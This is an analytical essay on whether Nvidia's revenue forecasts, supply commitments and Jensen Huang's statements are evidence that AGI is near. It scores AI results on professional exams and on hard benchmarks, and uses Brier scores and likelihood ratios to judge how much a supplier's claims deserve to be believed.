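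Garman had reason to offer this reassurance, because investors were asking about a bubble and Amazon expected to spend $200 billion on capital expenditure that year, over $50 billion more than analysts had predicted. To show that customers were benefiting, he described a meeting of around 150 senior technology leaders, where 90% raised their hands when asked if their AI investments had a "solidly positive" return or would have one within six months. The 90% could include people who only hoped for a return, and a show of hands in front of a supplier is weak evidence in any case. The claim about pent-up demand is still plausible because companies usually take years to reorganize their work around a new technology, as Nadella also said of the Industrial Revolution.

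Even if Garman is right, Nvidia's forecasts could fail. His statement supports a forecast of steady use, but Nvidia is forecasting rapid growth, and its chip sales depend on cloud companies adding capacity. If models stopped improving, Amazon could keep its existing capacity full while orders for new chips fell sharply.

### Next year's growth

On 26 August 2026 Nvidia forecast that revenue would grow by about 70% in its fiscal year 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028. It was the company's first forecast for a whole year ahead, and analysts had expected about 44% (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). Kress called it a "supply-constrained outlook", meaning it reflected how much Nvidia could make, whereas customers' own forecasts pointed to a doubling. On 17 November she raised the figure to about 75%, by which time the base had also risen, NDTV Profit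 reported.

This forecast could hold without AGI. Nvidia's suppliers must deliver on time, and customers must have finished buildings with enough power for the machines. Customers must also accept price increases that take effect at the start of the fiscal year. The 75% is also not a forecast of how much computing will grow. Nvidia earns about $25 billion from each gigawatt of Blackwell systems and about $40 billion from each gigawatt of Vera Rubin, so customers who switched from Blackwell to Vera Rubin would raise Nvidia's revenue by 60% without buying more gigawatts.

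Belief in AGI matters more because it helps fund the laboratories that Kress expected to provide about a quarter of the next year's business. At 75% growth, their share would be about $185 billion. If investors lost faith in AGI, all of that revenue disappeared and no other customer bought the chips, Nvidia's revenue would still grow by about 31%. The difference between the two growth rates is a rough measure of how much of the forecast depends directly on the laboratories' funding, although a loss of faith on that scale would probably affect other customers too.

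Customers' forecasts aren't firm orders, and in a shortage buyers have a reason to ask for more than they need. Kress said that every major hyperscaler had placed purchase orders for Vera Rubin, which is better evidence of demand. But customers had paid only $2.8 billion in advance, or about 3% of one quarter's revenue, according to the quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed in August. Nvidia's commitments to its own suppliers were about a hundred times larger than those advance payments.

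Nvidia's shorter forecasts have a good record, at least recently. It forecast $91 billion for the quarter ending in July 2026 and took in $96.2 billion, then forecast $108 billion for the next quarter and took in $115.8 billion. Outsiders can check these demand forecasts within three months. Huang said the year-ahead forecast was meant to give customers, shareholders and suppliers the same information, because all of them were investing heavily. If suppliers build factories because they believe the forecast, they make it more likely to come true.

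### Checking the $390 billion

A supply commitment is a company's promise to buy parts or manufacturing capacity from its suppliers. Nvidia's supply commitments were $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. They rose to $119 billion in April, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia has to honour these promises or pay to change them, so they test whether its managers believe their own growth forecast.

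If the forecast is sincere, the amount due in fiscal 2028 should be close to the direct cost of the products Nvidia expects to sell that year. The estimate of that cost uses the three quarters of fiscal 2027 that Nvidia has reported, its fourth-quarter forecast, the 75% growth rate, and the gross margin of 72% to 73% it expects in fiscal 2028. A margin of 72% means direct costs are 28% of revenue.

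| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| First quarter of fiscal 2027, reported | $81.6 billion |
| Second quarter, reported | $96.2 billion |
| Third quarter, reported | $115.8 billion |
| Fourth quarter, forecast (plus or minus 3%) | $130 billion |
| Fiscal 2027 revenue | $423.7 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 revenue after 75% growth | $741.4 billion |
| Cost of sales at a 73% margin | $200.2 billion |
| Cost of sales at a 72% margin | $207.6 billion |
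| Supply commitments due in fiscal 2028 | $203 billion |

The $203 billion falls inside the range. The uncertainty in the fourth quarter widens the range only slightly, to between $198 billion and $210 billion. The growth rate is approximate, but each percentage point changes the cost by only a little over $1 billion. Fiscal 2027 has an extra week in its fourth quarter, for a total of 53. Measured per week, the forecast growth is closer to 78%, but the extra week doesn't change the sums in the table if Nvidia's 75% compares the two reported years.

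The match is this close partly by luck, because the two amounts don't cover exactly the same things. According to the August filing, the commitments are for data-centre systems, mainly memory and manufacturing facilities, for both current and future products. Some of what Nvidia buys in fiscal 2028 will go into machines it sells the year after, and some of what it sells that year will come from stock it already holds. Cost of sales also includes things the commitments leave out, such as parts for gaming chips and write-downs of unsold stock.

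The commitments also vary in how firm they are. Under the terms in the August filing, Nvidia can in some cases cancel, reschedule or adjust an agreement before it places a firm order, although doing so may cost money. If the same terms apply to the agreements it has signed since, only part of the $203 billion is a firm obligation. Unneeded commitments can still be expensive, and in the six months to July 2025 Nvidia charged $3.1 billion to its cost of sales for purchases it had promised to make but no longer needed.

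The schedule of payments shows that the money for fiscal 2028 appeared recently. The July amounts come from the filing and the October amounts from Tom's Hardware. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026), a German report based on Nvidia's commentary, gives the same $203 billion.

| Due in fiscal year | Commitments in July 2026 | Commitments in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
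| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

When Nvidia first forecast 70% growth, Morningstar calculated that this implied revenue of close to $700 billion. The direct cost of producing that revenue would be a little over $190 billion, and Nvidia's July commitments for the year covered less than half of that cost. Three months later, its commitments covered nearly all of the direct cost of an even higher forecast. Because Nvidia's managers had backed their forecast with contracts, it is hard to dismiss as talk meant to lift the share price.

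But some of the increase reflects higher memory prices. Nvidia attributed the latest rise mainly to multiyear agreements to buy memory, and Kress had said in August that memory prices were rising faster than the company expected. A buyer that fears higher prices may sign early for parts it would have bought anyway.

If Nvidia is wrong, its promises would also cost it less than their size suggests. If revenue grows in fiscal 2028 by the 44% that analysts expected before August, it would be about $610 billion, and the cost of sales would be about $168 billion. Nvidia would then have about $35 billion of parts and capacity it didn't need that year. That is roughly half of its net profit in a single quarter, and it could probably use some of the parts later.

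News reports give larger totals for Nvidia's commitments, but the two largest don't belong in this comparison. Hardwareluxx gives $518 billion for all future obligations, and Tom's Hardware gives $540 billion for supply commitments, guarantees and agreements with neoclouds combined. The $390 billion excludes $102 billion of cloud agreements and data-centre leases, up from $74 billion in July. According to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026), these provide infrastructure for Nvidia's own research and development, such as designing chips and building models, so most of their cost should count as research spending.

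The $390 billion is good evidence that Nvidia's managers expect customers to keep buying through fiscal 2028 and into 2029. It is weaker evidence that customers will do so, because the promise is Nvidia's, not theirs. Nvidia also built its forecast around the supply it could secure, so the forecast and the $390 billion come from the same plan, and neither is independent evidence for the other. Still, Nvidia sees its customers' building schedules and orders, so it has better information about next year's purchases than almost anyone outside the company.

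Nvidia's purchase commitments are very weak evidence about AGI, because Nvidia can recover the money without it. About 93% of the total falls due by the end of January 2029, before Huang's Stanford deadline of March 2029. Nvidia needs customers who will pay for machines in 2027 and 2028, whether those customers run coding agents, recommend videos or compete to build AGI. The small amount due after January 2029 isn't evidence against AGI, either, because few companies sign purchase agreements that far ahead.

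### What sales and slumps can't tell you

Nvidia could meet its revenue forecast without AGI being near, though some people will cite the revenue as proof that it is. Sales would be strong if today's models had spread to more offices, if rival developers were buying chips out of fear of falling behind, or if prices had risen. While supply is short, revenue mostly measures how many chips Nvidia can get made. Evidence about AGI would have to come from what customers do with the chips, such as running whole jobs without people and producing work that holds up under independent checks.

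Outsiders have also had trouble telling why people buy Nvidia's chips. In 2017 and 2018, investors could not tell from strong sales alone whether the buyers were gamers or cryptocurrency miners. Shareholders have been suing the company since 2018 over what it told them about the effect of mining on demand for its graphics processors in those years. A federal court allowed the case to proceed as a class action in March 2026.

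A fall in spending could mislead people in the opposite direction. Morningstar's note lists doubts about AI's revenue and practical uses as a possible cause of a future downturn. Those doubts concern whether customers earn enough to justify the cost, and an extremely capable system could still lose money for the company that runs it. Spending could also fall because lenders refused to finance data centres, or because newer chips did the same work with fewer machines. A slump would count against AGI arriving soon if developers cut their orders because larger training runs had stopped producing better models. Even then, the training results would be the evidence, and the cancelled orders would only be a reason to look for them.

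In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, one of its AI chips, to China. Demand for the chip fell, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. Demand fell because of a trade rule, not because of what AI could do, and AI companies continued to release new models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 four months later.

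## Scoring the five-year forecast of March 2024

Huang guessed at Stanford that AI would do well on every test by 1 March 2029. Exam results, unlike Nvidia's sales, can show whether AI is on course to do so. By the end of November 2026, more than half of his five years had passed. He left several points open, and the result depends largely on how a scorer settles them.

### Rules to settle before scoring

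The score depends most on which tests are on the list. "You make that list of tests," Huang told his questioner, according to Nellis, and the industry would then work on it. This suggests a list fixed at the start, so only tests that existed in March 2024 would count. That would include GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions from late 2023, but not Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions released in 2025.

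If a scorer instead counted every test that exists on the due date, the forecast could hardly succeed, because there would always be a recent test on which AI did badly. Researchers write new tests because models have mastered the old ones, and they tend to keep the questions that current models get wrong.

"Every single one" is also a much stronger claim than "most". Suppose the list has 200 exams and AI has a 99% chance of doing well on each. If the results were independent, the chance of doing well on all 200 would be 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. In practice the chance would be higher, because a model that does well in one medical specialty will probably do well in another.

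Huang's "we" meant the whole industry, so it seems fair to use the best available model for each exam. A stricter scorer could require one model to do well on all of them, since he was answering a question about general intelligence. Researchers have mostly tested different models on different exams, so their results are mainly useful for the first approach.

The scorer also needs a standard for "do well", such as the pass mark, the average candidate's score or an expert's score. They must then decide whether the AI has to interpret pictures, whether it may reason at length before answering, and who marks its essays.

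### Gastroenterology

A 2023 study supports Nellis's remark that AI struggled with gastroenterology tests. Researchers at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research in New York gave two versions of ChatGPT 455 questions from the American College of Gastroenterology's (ACG) 2021 and 2022 self-assessment tests. Version 3 scored 65.1% and version 4 scored 62.4%, both below the 70% pass mark, according to Healio's *ChatGPT fails ACG tests, ‘should be validated’ before use in gastroenterology* (2023).

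Other researchers got better results from GPT-4. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* (Simsek, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which it scored 76.3% on text questions from the ACG tests, against 75.7% for the average human examinee. Another team raised GPT-4's score on specialty gastroenterology exams from 60.3% to 80.7% with better prompts and techniques such as letting it look up reference material. So the 2023 failure was partly due to how the researchers posed the questions.

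*DeepSeek passes GI board exam*, published by Becker's ASC, reports that DeepSeek, a newer Chinese model, scored 81.5% on the same 455 questions, or about 371 correct. The two full tests have 600 questions, and the researchers left out the other 145. DeepSeek would probably pass the full set, because it would need only 49 of those 145 (34%) to reach the passing score of 420.

Simsek and colleagues tested five models from January 2025 on 203 text questions from two commercial question banks, asking each question five times. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 84.0%, and all five models beat the real exam's 61.5% pass mark. Four gastroenterologists who answered the same questions averaged 50.9%. This comparison favors the models, because two of the four were trainees who had never studied for the exam. The two who had passed it averaged 62.8%.

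The strongest result comes from Poland's official gastroenterology specialty exam of spring 2025. Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o*, typed all 120 questions into ChatGPT in Polish. GPT-5 answered 104 correctly (86.7%), and the older GPT-4o answered 102. Candidates need 60% to pass. The examiners later withdrew two questions as unclear, which raises GPT-5's score to 88.1%.

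| Questions | Best model | Score | Pass mark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACG self-assessments, 455 questions | ChatGPT-3 | 65.1% | 70% | Healio |
| The same 455 questions | DeepSeek | 81.5% | 70% | Becker's ASC |
| European exam preparation, 203 questions | o1 | 84.0% | 61.5% | Simsek and colleagues |
| Official Polish exam, 120 questions | GPT-5 | 86.7% | 60% | Jaworski and colleagues |

People who took the ACG's 2022 test averaged 74.5%, according to *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025), so DeepSeek's 81.5% is above both the pass mark and that average. But Arvind Trindade, who led the 2023 study, told The Hospitalist (2023) that "you might expect a physician to score 99%, or at least 95%". No model in the table reaches 95%.

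Images are a bigger problem. Gastroenterologists spend much of their time looking at images from inside the gut, and several of these studies left out image questions. *Benchmarking proprietary and open-source language and vision-language models for gastroenterology clinical reasoning* (Al Shabeeb, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models the original image didn't improve their answers to image questions. A caption written by a person improved them by about 10%, which suggests that the models had the medical knowledge but couldn't pick out the relevant details in the images.

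Newer models interpret medical images better, though not yet as well as doctors. *GI-Bench* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models with three junior endoscopists and three trainees on real endoscopy images. The best models scored 0.641 for diagnosis, on a measure that weights rare and common conditions equally and where 1 is perfect. That was ahead of the trainees' 0.492 and not significantly behind the junior endoscopists' 0.727. The models did worse at drawing a box around the problem. The best model's boxes overlapped the experts' boxes by 0.345 on average, where 1 is a perfect match, while the human groups scored above 0.506. The models' reports were more readable than the doctors' but had more factual errors.

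Test conditions can also produce very low scores. AJMC's *AI Chatbots Score Below 28% on Colorectal Cancer Questions* (2026) describes a pilot study in which researchers gave six chatbots 137 questions and allowed them to reply only with the letter of the answer. The best scored 27.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 14.6%. Four of the six scored below 20%, which is what blind guessing would average on questions with five options and one right answer. Unless the questions had more options or several right answers, something about the set-up probably went wrong, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI can pass an exam.

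If Huang's forecast requires AI to reach the pass mark, AI has met it on written gastroenterology questions, more than three years before the deadline. The forecast would still be unsettled for an exam that required reading images at a specialist's level.

### The bar exam and other law exams

AI could already pass the US bar exam when Huang spoke, but lawyers have argued about how well it did. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this figure matched results from the February sitting of the Illinois exam, when most candidates are retaking it after failing in July. GPT-4 ranked around the 68th percentile against July candidates and around the 62nd against first-time candidates nationally. Among people who passed, it ranked around the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the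 essays.

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. Depending on the comparison group, a scorer could say that it did very well or that it did slightly worse than a typical new lawyer. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice half of the result but found several problems with how the essays had been graded.

More recent results on bar questions are good, but they come from Descrybe, which sells a product that competes with the models it tested. Its *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026) reports that, of 200 multiple-choice practice questions, ChatGPT 5.2 answered 187 correctly, Gemini 3 Pro 184 and Claude Opus 4.5 177. Descrybe says its own product answered all 200 correctly. The company concedes that any of the systems may have seen the questions during training. The test also covers only the multiple-choice half of the exam, on which GPT-4 was already strong.

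Professors at the University of Maryland tested AI on essays more directly by giving it their own final exams and grading it on the same curve as their students. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 earned grades from A+ to B. A year later, GPT-5.5 earned grades from A+ to B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors thought the newer model might even have done slightly worse, because o3 got its lowest grade after the Supreme Court had overruled a central precedent in administrative law, a change that came too late for o3's training data.

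Researchers suggested that progress on law exams may have levelled off, but warned that their sample was small. The grading scale may explain part of the plateau, since a model that already gets an A+ in some courses can't get a higher grade there. A plateau at that level would matter for Huang's forecast only if "do well" means beating nearly every student.

American exams are an easy case for models trained largely on English text. Elsewhere the results vary more:

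- In *TW-LegalBench* (2026), five models reached the threshold for Taiwan's bar exam, and three of them came close to the average successful candidate. AI judges marked the essays, however, so official examiners might not agree.
- In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight models answered essay questions from the Thai bar exam. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 20 marks out of 30, where 15 is a pass. The researchers count two passes among the eight, although GPT-5.4 Pro's 16 marks would appear to make a third. Of 42 students, 15 passed.
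- In *GPBam* (2026), 32 models wrote legal opinions on 81 German public-law cases. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 out of 100, Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1, and the next best 43.8. As a check on the marking, the researchers submitted expert answers to the wrong case, which scored zero, so fluent legal German wasn't enough.

The Thai exam counts as a success for Huang's forecast if he meant that the best available AI would pass, but as a failure if he meant that every leading model would.

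Question format also affects scores. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from university law exams, GPT-5.2 got 52.5% of multiple-choice questions right when each had 16 possible answers. That is far above the roughly 6% expected from guessing, but far below the 93.5% that the same generation of ChatGPT scored on the bar questions. The questions themselves differ too, so format can't explain the whole gap.

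Both example exams therefore support the forecast if passing is enough. The forecast may also cover thousands of exams that nobody has tried, and practical tests in which a candidate examines a patient or drives a car. If it does, AI is still far from passing "every single one."

### Tests written to be hard for AI

Some tests measure how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar, which professional exams hardly do. The best known is ARC-AGI, created by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Kahn notes that people usually see the pattern within seconds.

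The first version of ARC-AGI dates from 2019, so it belongs on a list of tests fixed in March 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has verified a score of 98% on it by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two harder versions followed, and the latest, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It replaces the static puzzles with small interactive worlds whose goals the player must discover.

People can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 environments. When the test was released, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

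The same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and keeps track of what has happened so far. The lower score came from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's model, and the higher one from a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models. Someone asking whether AI can do the test at all could reasonably prefer 99.9%, since customers also use models with supporting software. Huang didn't specify in his forecast which kind of score would count.

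Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, rose similarly sharply. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and later solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

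In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so earlier scores may have counted some correct answers as wrong. The 5% and 97.6% scores therefore come from slightly different tests, though errors on that scale couldn't explain most of the gain.

These results support Huang's forecast and go beyond what it requires, since FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 didn't exist when he made it. They also weaken the objection that AI passes exams only by memorizing them. They don't establish that AI does well on every such test, and Chollet and others will write new ones.

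### Tasks that take hours

Exams rarely last more than a day, but much of people's work takes longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a time horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, a leading model when Huang spoke, and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In the spring of 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 250 times as long as GPT-4's. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current collection has too few long tasks. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

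A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with two days of work, since it fails half of the tasks of that length. The measure is also weak evidence of how well models do work outside software, such as the freelance jobs of the Remote Labor Index, where even the best model still fails more often than it succeeds.

Huang's forecast can't be scored on long tasks, because he was talking about tests and didn't specify a task length or success rate. The time horizons show that the exam definition of AGI is much weaker than the work definition. A model can pass a gastroenterology exam in minutes and still fail half the time on a project that would take a programmer two days.

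### The company worth a billion dollars

Huang said Fridman's March 2026 definition had already been met, so a scorer can check the claim without waiting for a deadline. The scorer would need evidence that an AI chose the product, found the customers and managed the work, with people doing only what the law requires, such as signing the company's registration papers. Investors or a buyer would have to value the company at more than $1 billion. To count as "successful", the company should also stay open for a reasonable time, perhaps a year.

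Huang's looser version, a product that earns a billion dollars and then closes, would be easier to check, since sales leave records.

The hardest case to judge would be a billion-dollar company with one human founder and many AI agents. The agents might do nearly all of the work while the founder made the few decisions that mattered. That would be a remarkable example of what a person can do with AI, but it would not show that an AI can run a company.

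In September 2026, Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson still called the idea of an AI agent building a billion-dollar start-up hypothetical. The lack of a known case doesn't prove that today's agents can't do it. If one start-up in 10,000 reached a billion dollars and agents were as good as typical founders, agents would succeed about once in 10,000 serious attempts. One success among thousands of attempts could also be luck. Most people couldn't meet this standard either, which makes it a poor test of whether AI matches people.

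### What independent forecasters expect

On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, two long-running questions about AGI drew about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. In July 2026 the median forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. To qualify, a single system must, among other things, pass a conversation test, score well on the math section of the SAT and learn an old video game. The median forecast for a stronger version, whose requirements include assembling a complicated model car, was October 2032.

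Huang's deadline falls about six months after the first date and three and a half years before the second. His exam standard is closer to the one used for the first date, because neither requires a robot. His is broader in that it covers every exam, but it doesn't require holding a conversation or playing a game.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, set a much harder standard when it surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026. An AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an unusually good record of predictions, expected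 it in 2047.

Huang and the experts differ by about two decades mostly because they use different definitions. An AI could do well on every written exam in 2029 and still fall short of the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and engineers at their actual jobs. The institute's researchers have also said that recent test results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress, so the experts' dates may be too late.

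Both groups made their forecasts in 2026, after seeing two more years of progress than Huang had when he spoke. A fair comparison would use forecasts made in the same month about the same event.

### Putting a number on the forecast

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability that someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't:

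Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A person who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Huang gave no probability, so his forecast has no Brier score. "I'm guessing" could mean anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain. The table shows what the scores would be at 60% and 90% if the results published so far were final.

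| Reading of the forecast | Outcome on results so far | Score if he meant 60% | Score if he meant 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best model passes written exams that existed in March 2024 | True, if untried exams go the same way | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| The best model scores at least 95% on those exams | False | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| The best model matches people on ARC-AGI-3 | False with the standard harness, true with the other | 0.36 or 0.16 | 0.81 or 0.01 |
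| AI does well on tasks that take days | Impossible to say, since he set no success rate | None | None |

A confident forecaster's score can be excellent or terrible depending on how the scorer interprets the forecast, so the scorer should settle on an interpretation before looking at the results, and certainly before March 2029.

Even a clear success would prove little about Huang's skill. A forecaster who gives every claim a 90% chance but is right only half the time would have a Brier score of 0.01 after one success, better than the 0.25 of a rival who always says 50%. Over many forecasts, the first forecaster's average would rise to about 0.41, worse than the rival's 0.25. One result can't distinguish this forecaster from one who is right nine times in ten.

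Huang's DealBook forecast is too similar to this one to count as a second test, since the two would probably succeed or fail together. Scoring a success would also require comparing it with what other people expected at the time. AI could already pass the bar exam in March 2024, so predicting that it would pass more exams was not especially bold. Anyone who made the same prediction with a stated probability would deserve more credit.

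## Deciding how much weight a supplier's forecast deserves

Anyone who has to make a decision before 2029 can't wait to see whether Huang's forecast comes true. They have to judge how much a supplier's statement should change their existing estimate of how close AGI is, given that the supplier has inside knowledge but also benefits from being believed.

### When talk is cheap

As a made-up example, suppose that saying "AGI is near" will bring a supplier $100 million in extra profit, and that being wrong will cost it $20 million in lost trust. The supplier comes out ahead by making the statement even if its chief executive thinks AGI has no chance of arriving soon, so listeners can't infer from it what the executive believes. If being wrong cost $200 million, the supplier could expect to profit only if the executive thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive soon, so listeners could learn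 something from the statement.

The penalty for a wrong claim about AGI is small, partly because nobody has a track record to lose. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts against which to check anyone's accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute ties its panellists' rewards to the accuracy of their answers, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, but no supplier is known to pay its chief executive that way.

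Even an honest executive may be bad at forecasting AGI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on psychological research showing that experts tend to do well on tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, and badly on unique tasks where feedback comes late or never. Nvidia's managers get feedback on their revenue forecasts every quarter but not on AGI forecasts, so an executive who is skilled at forecasting chip sales may be no better than others at forecasting AGI.

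Armstrong and Sotala also wrote that chief executives are generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else, however good they are in their own field. That is too harsh on Huang, whose company has designed chips around AI models for years. But designing the chips is different from finding out what the next model can do.

### What a supplier can see

Outsiders have been badly wrong about things suppliers know well. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the same group made predictions about growth in training compute that have already proved false. A chip company taking the orders would have had a much better idea of that growth.

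Sarma and colleagues accordingly count investment as real evidence, calling it "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". They also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The two positions are compatible, since a reader can take a company's spending seriously and its speeches less so. (Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their text, under the researchers' direction, which sits a little awkwardly with the advice about independence.)

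But most of what a supplier sees is evidence about demand.

| What a supplier may see | What it shows about demand | What it shows about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and deposits | How much customers plan to buy | Only what customers expect |
| Customers' sites and power contracts | When they can install the chips | How large training runs could become |
| Speed and cost of chips not yet on sale | What customers may pay for | Which larger models and longer agent runs will become affordable |
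| How customers use rented computers | Whether they are filling them | Perhaps whether agents work for longer without people |
| Work with a laboratory on an unreleased model | Little | How good the model is, though the laboratory knows more |

How much the middle rows bear on AGI depends on whether it needs only what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind" or also what they call "insight". Grind is progress that comes from hard work and money, which people can predict fairly well, while insight is a new idea, and hardly anyone can say when it will come. If AGI needs only bigger training runs, a supplier that knows how much computing its customers will have in 2029 knows something important about the date. If AGI also needs a new way for models to learn from experience, the supplier's order book is almost no help in predicting when somebody will think of one. Armstrong and Sotala would accept a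 forecast based on grind only if the forecaster made a good case that grind is enough. Huang didn't make that case in the statements quoted earlier.

Suppliers' private knowledge may become more valuable if developers release less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The public would then see older models, while a cloud company might notice a laboratory moving its rented chips from serving customers to internal research. But the cloud company wouldn't necessarily see what the new system could do.

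### A motive doesn't make a claim false

A supplier that benefits from its AGI forecast may still be right. Its commercial interest affects how readily it makes the forecast but doesn't make the forecast false. TechRadar's columnist made a similar point about Huang's dismissal of AGI milestones, writing in the headline that "he may be right for the wrong reason".

A motive matters because it makes a false statement more likely. To see how much, compare two probabilities, namely the chance that the speaker would make the statement if it were true and the chance that they would make it if it were false. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. A listener expresses their belief as odds and multiplies:

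odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

The percentages in the next examples are invented to show the method. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near, using a definition and date they have written down. They think a supplier would say AGI is near with 90% probability if it were, and 70% if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. Multiplying the listener's starting odds of 30:70, or 0.43, by this ratio gives odds of 0.55, or a probability of about 36%.

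The same sum can be done by counting 100 such situations. AGI is near in 30, and the supplier says so in 27 of them. It isn't near in the other 70, but the supplier says it is in 49. So the supplier says AGI is near 76 times and is right in 27 of them, or 36%.

A confident announcement by somebody who may be very well informed moves the listener by only six percentage points. A speaker with the same knowledge but no stake, who would say "near" only 20% of the time when AGI wasn't near, would move the listener from 30% to 66%.

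A supplier's claim that AGI is near can still raise a listener's estimate, even though the supplier has a financial interest in making it. The claim should lower the estimate only if the supplier is more likely to make it when it is false. This could happen if suppliers talked about AGI more when customers doubted the technology than when customers were queuing for chips. Suppose a supplier predicts near-term AGI 60% of the time when AGI is near and 80% of the time when it isn't. A listener who started at 30% should then drop to about 24%. But a critic needs evidence of this pattern beyond the supplier's financial interest.

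### Praise for a customer's model

Huang's post about GPT-6 Astra is weaker evidence than a typical supplier's claim, because congratulating a large customer on a launch is ordinary courtesy. Suppose there was a 95% chance he would praise the model in those terms if it were AGI, and an 85% chance if it were merely very good. The post would then raise a listener's probability that the model is AGI from 30% to 32%.

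Even that may be too much, because Greg Brockman had already announced the "AGI era". Suppose three suppliers repeat one developer's claim. On the first set of numbers, the claim itself raises the listener's estimate from 30% to 36%. If the suppliers would have repeated it whether or not it was true, their statements have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the estimate stays at 36%. A listener who wrongly treated three statements as independent, each with a ratio of 1.29, would multiply the odds by about 2.13 and get 48%.

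TechSpot's article on the post names four people, Altman, Son, Brockman and Huang, who have said that AGI would come by 2030 or is already here. Altman and Brockman run OpenAI, Son's company is one of its largest investors, and Huang's company supplies its chips and guarantees its largest campus. The four may have reached their views separately, but most of them have money in OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent forecasts would be.

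TechSpot also reported that Astra scored nearly perfectly on several tests while trailing Anthropic's Claude on others. Listeners would have more reason to trust a supplier that mentioned the weak results too, since one that only wanted to please the customer would leave them out.

### Statements that seem to cost the speaker

Lawyers have long given extra credit to a "statement against interest", because people seldom say things that damage them unless they believe them. Likelihood ratios show how much such a statement can change an estimate. Suppose a supplier would say "AGI is far off" only 5% of the time if it were near and 20% of the time if it weren't. A listener who starts with a 30% probability that AGI is near should drop to about 10% on hearing this, a much bigger change than the six points from hearing "near".

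On these numbers, the supplier makes neither claim 5% of the time when AGI is near and 10% of the time when it isn't. Avoiding the question would therefore also be evidence, lowering the listener's probability that AGI is near to about 18%, but only if somebody had asked directly.

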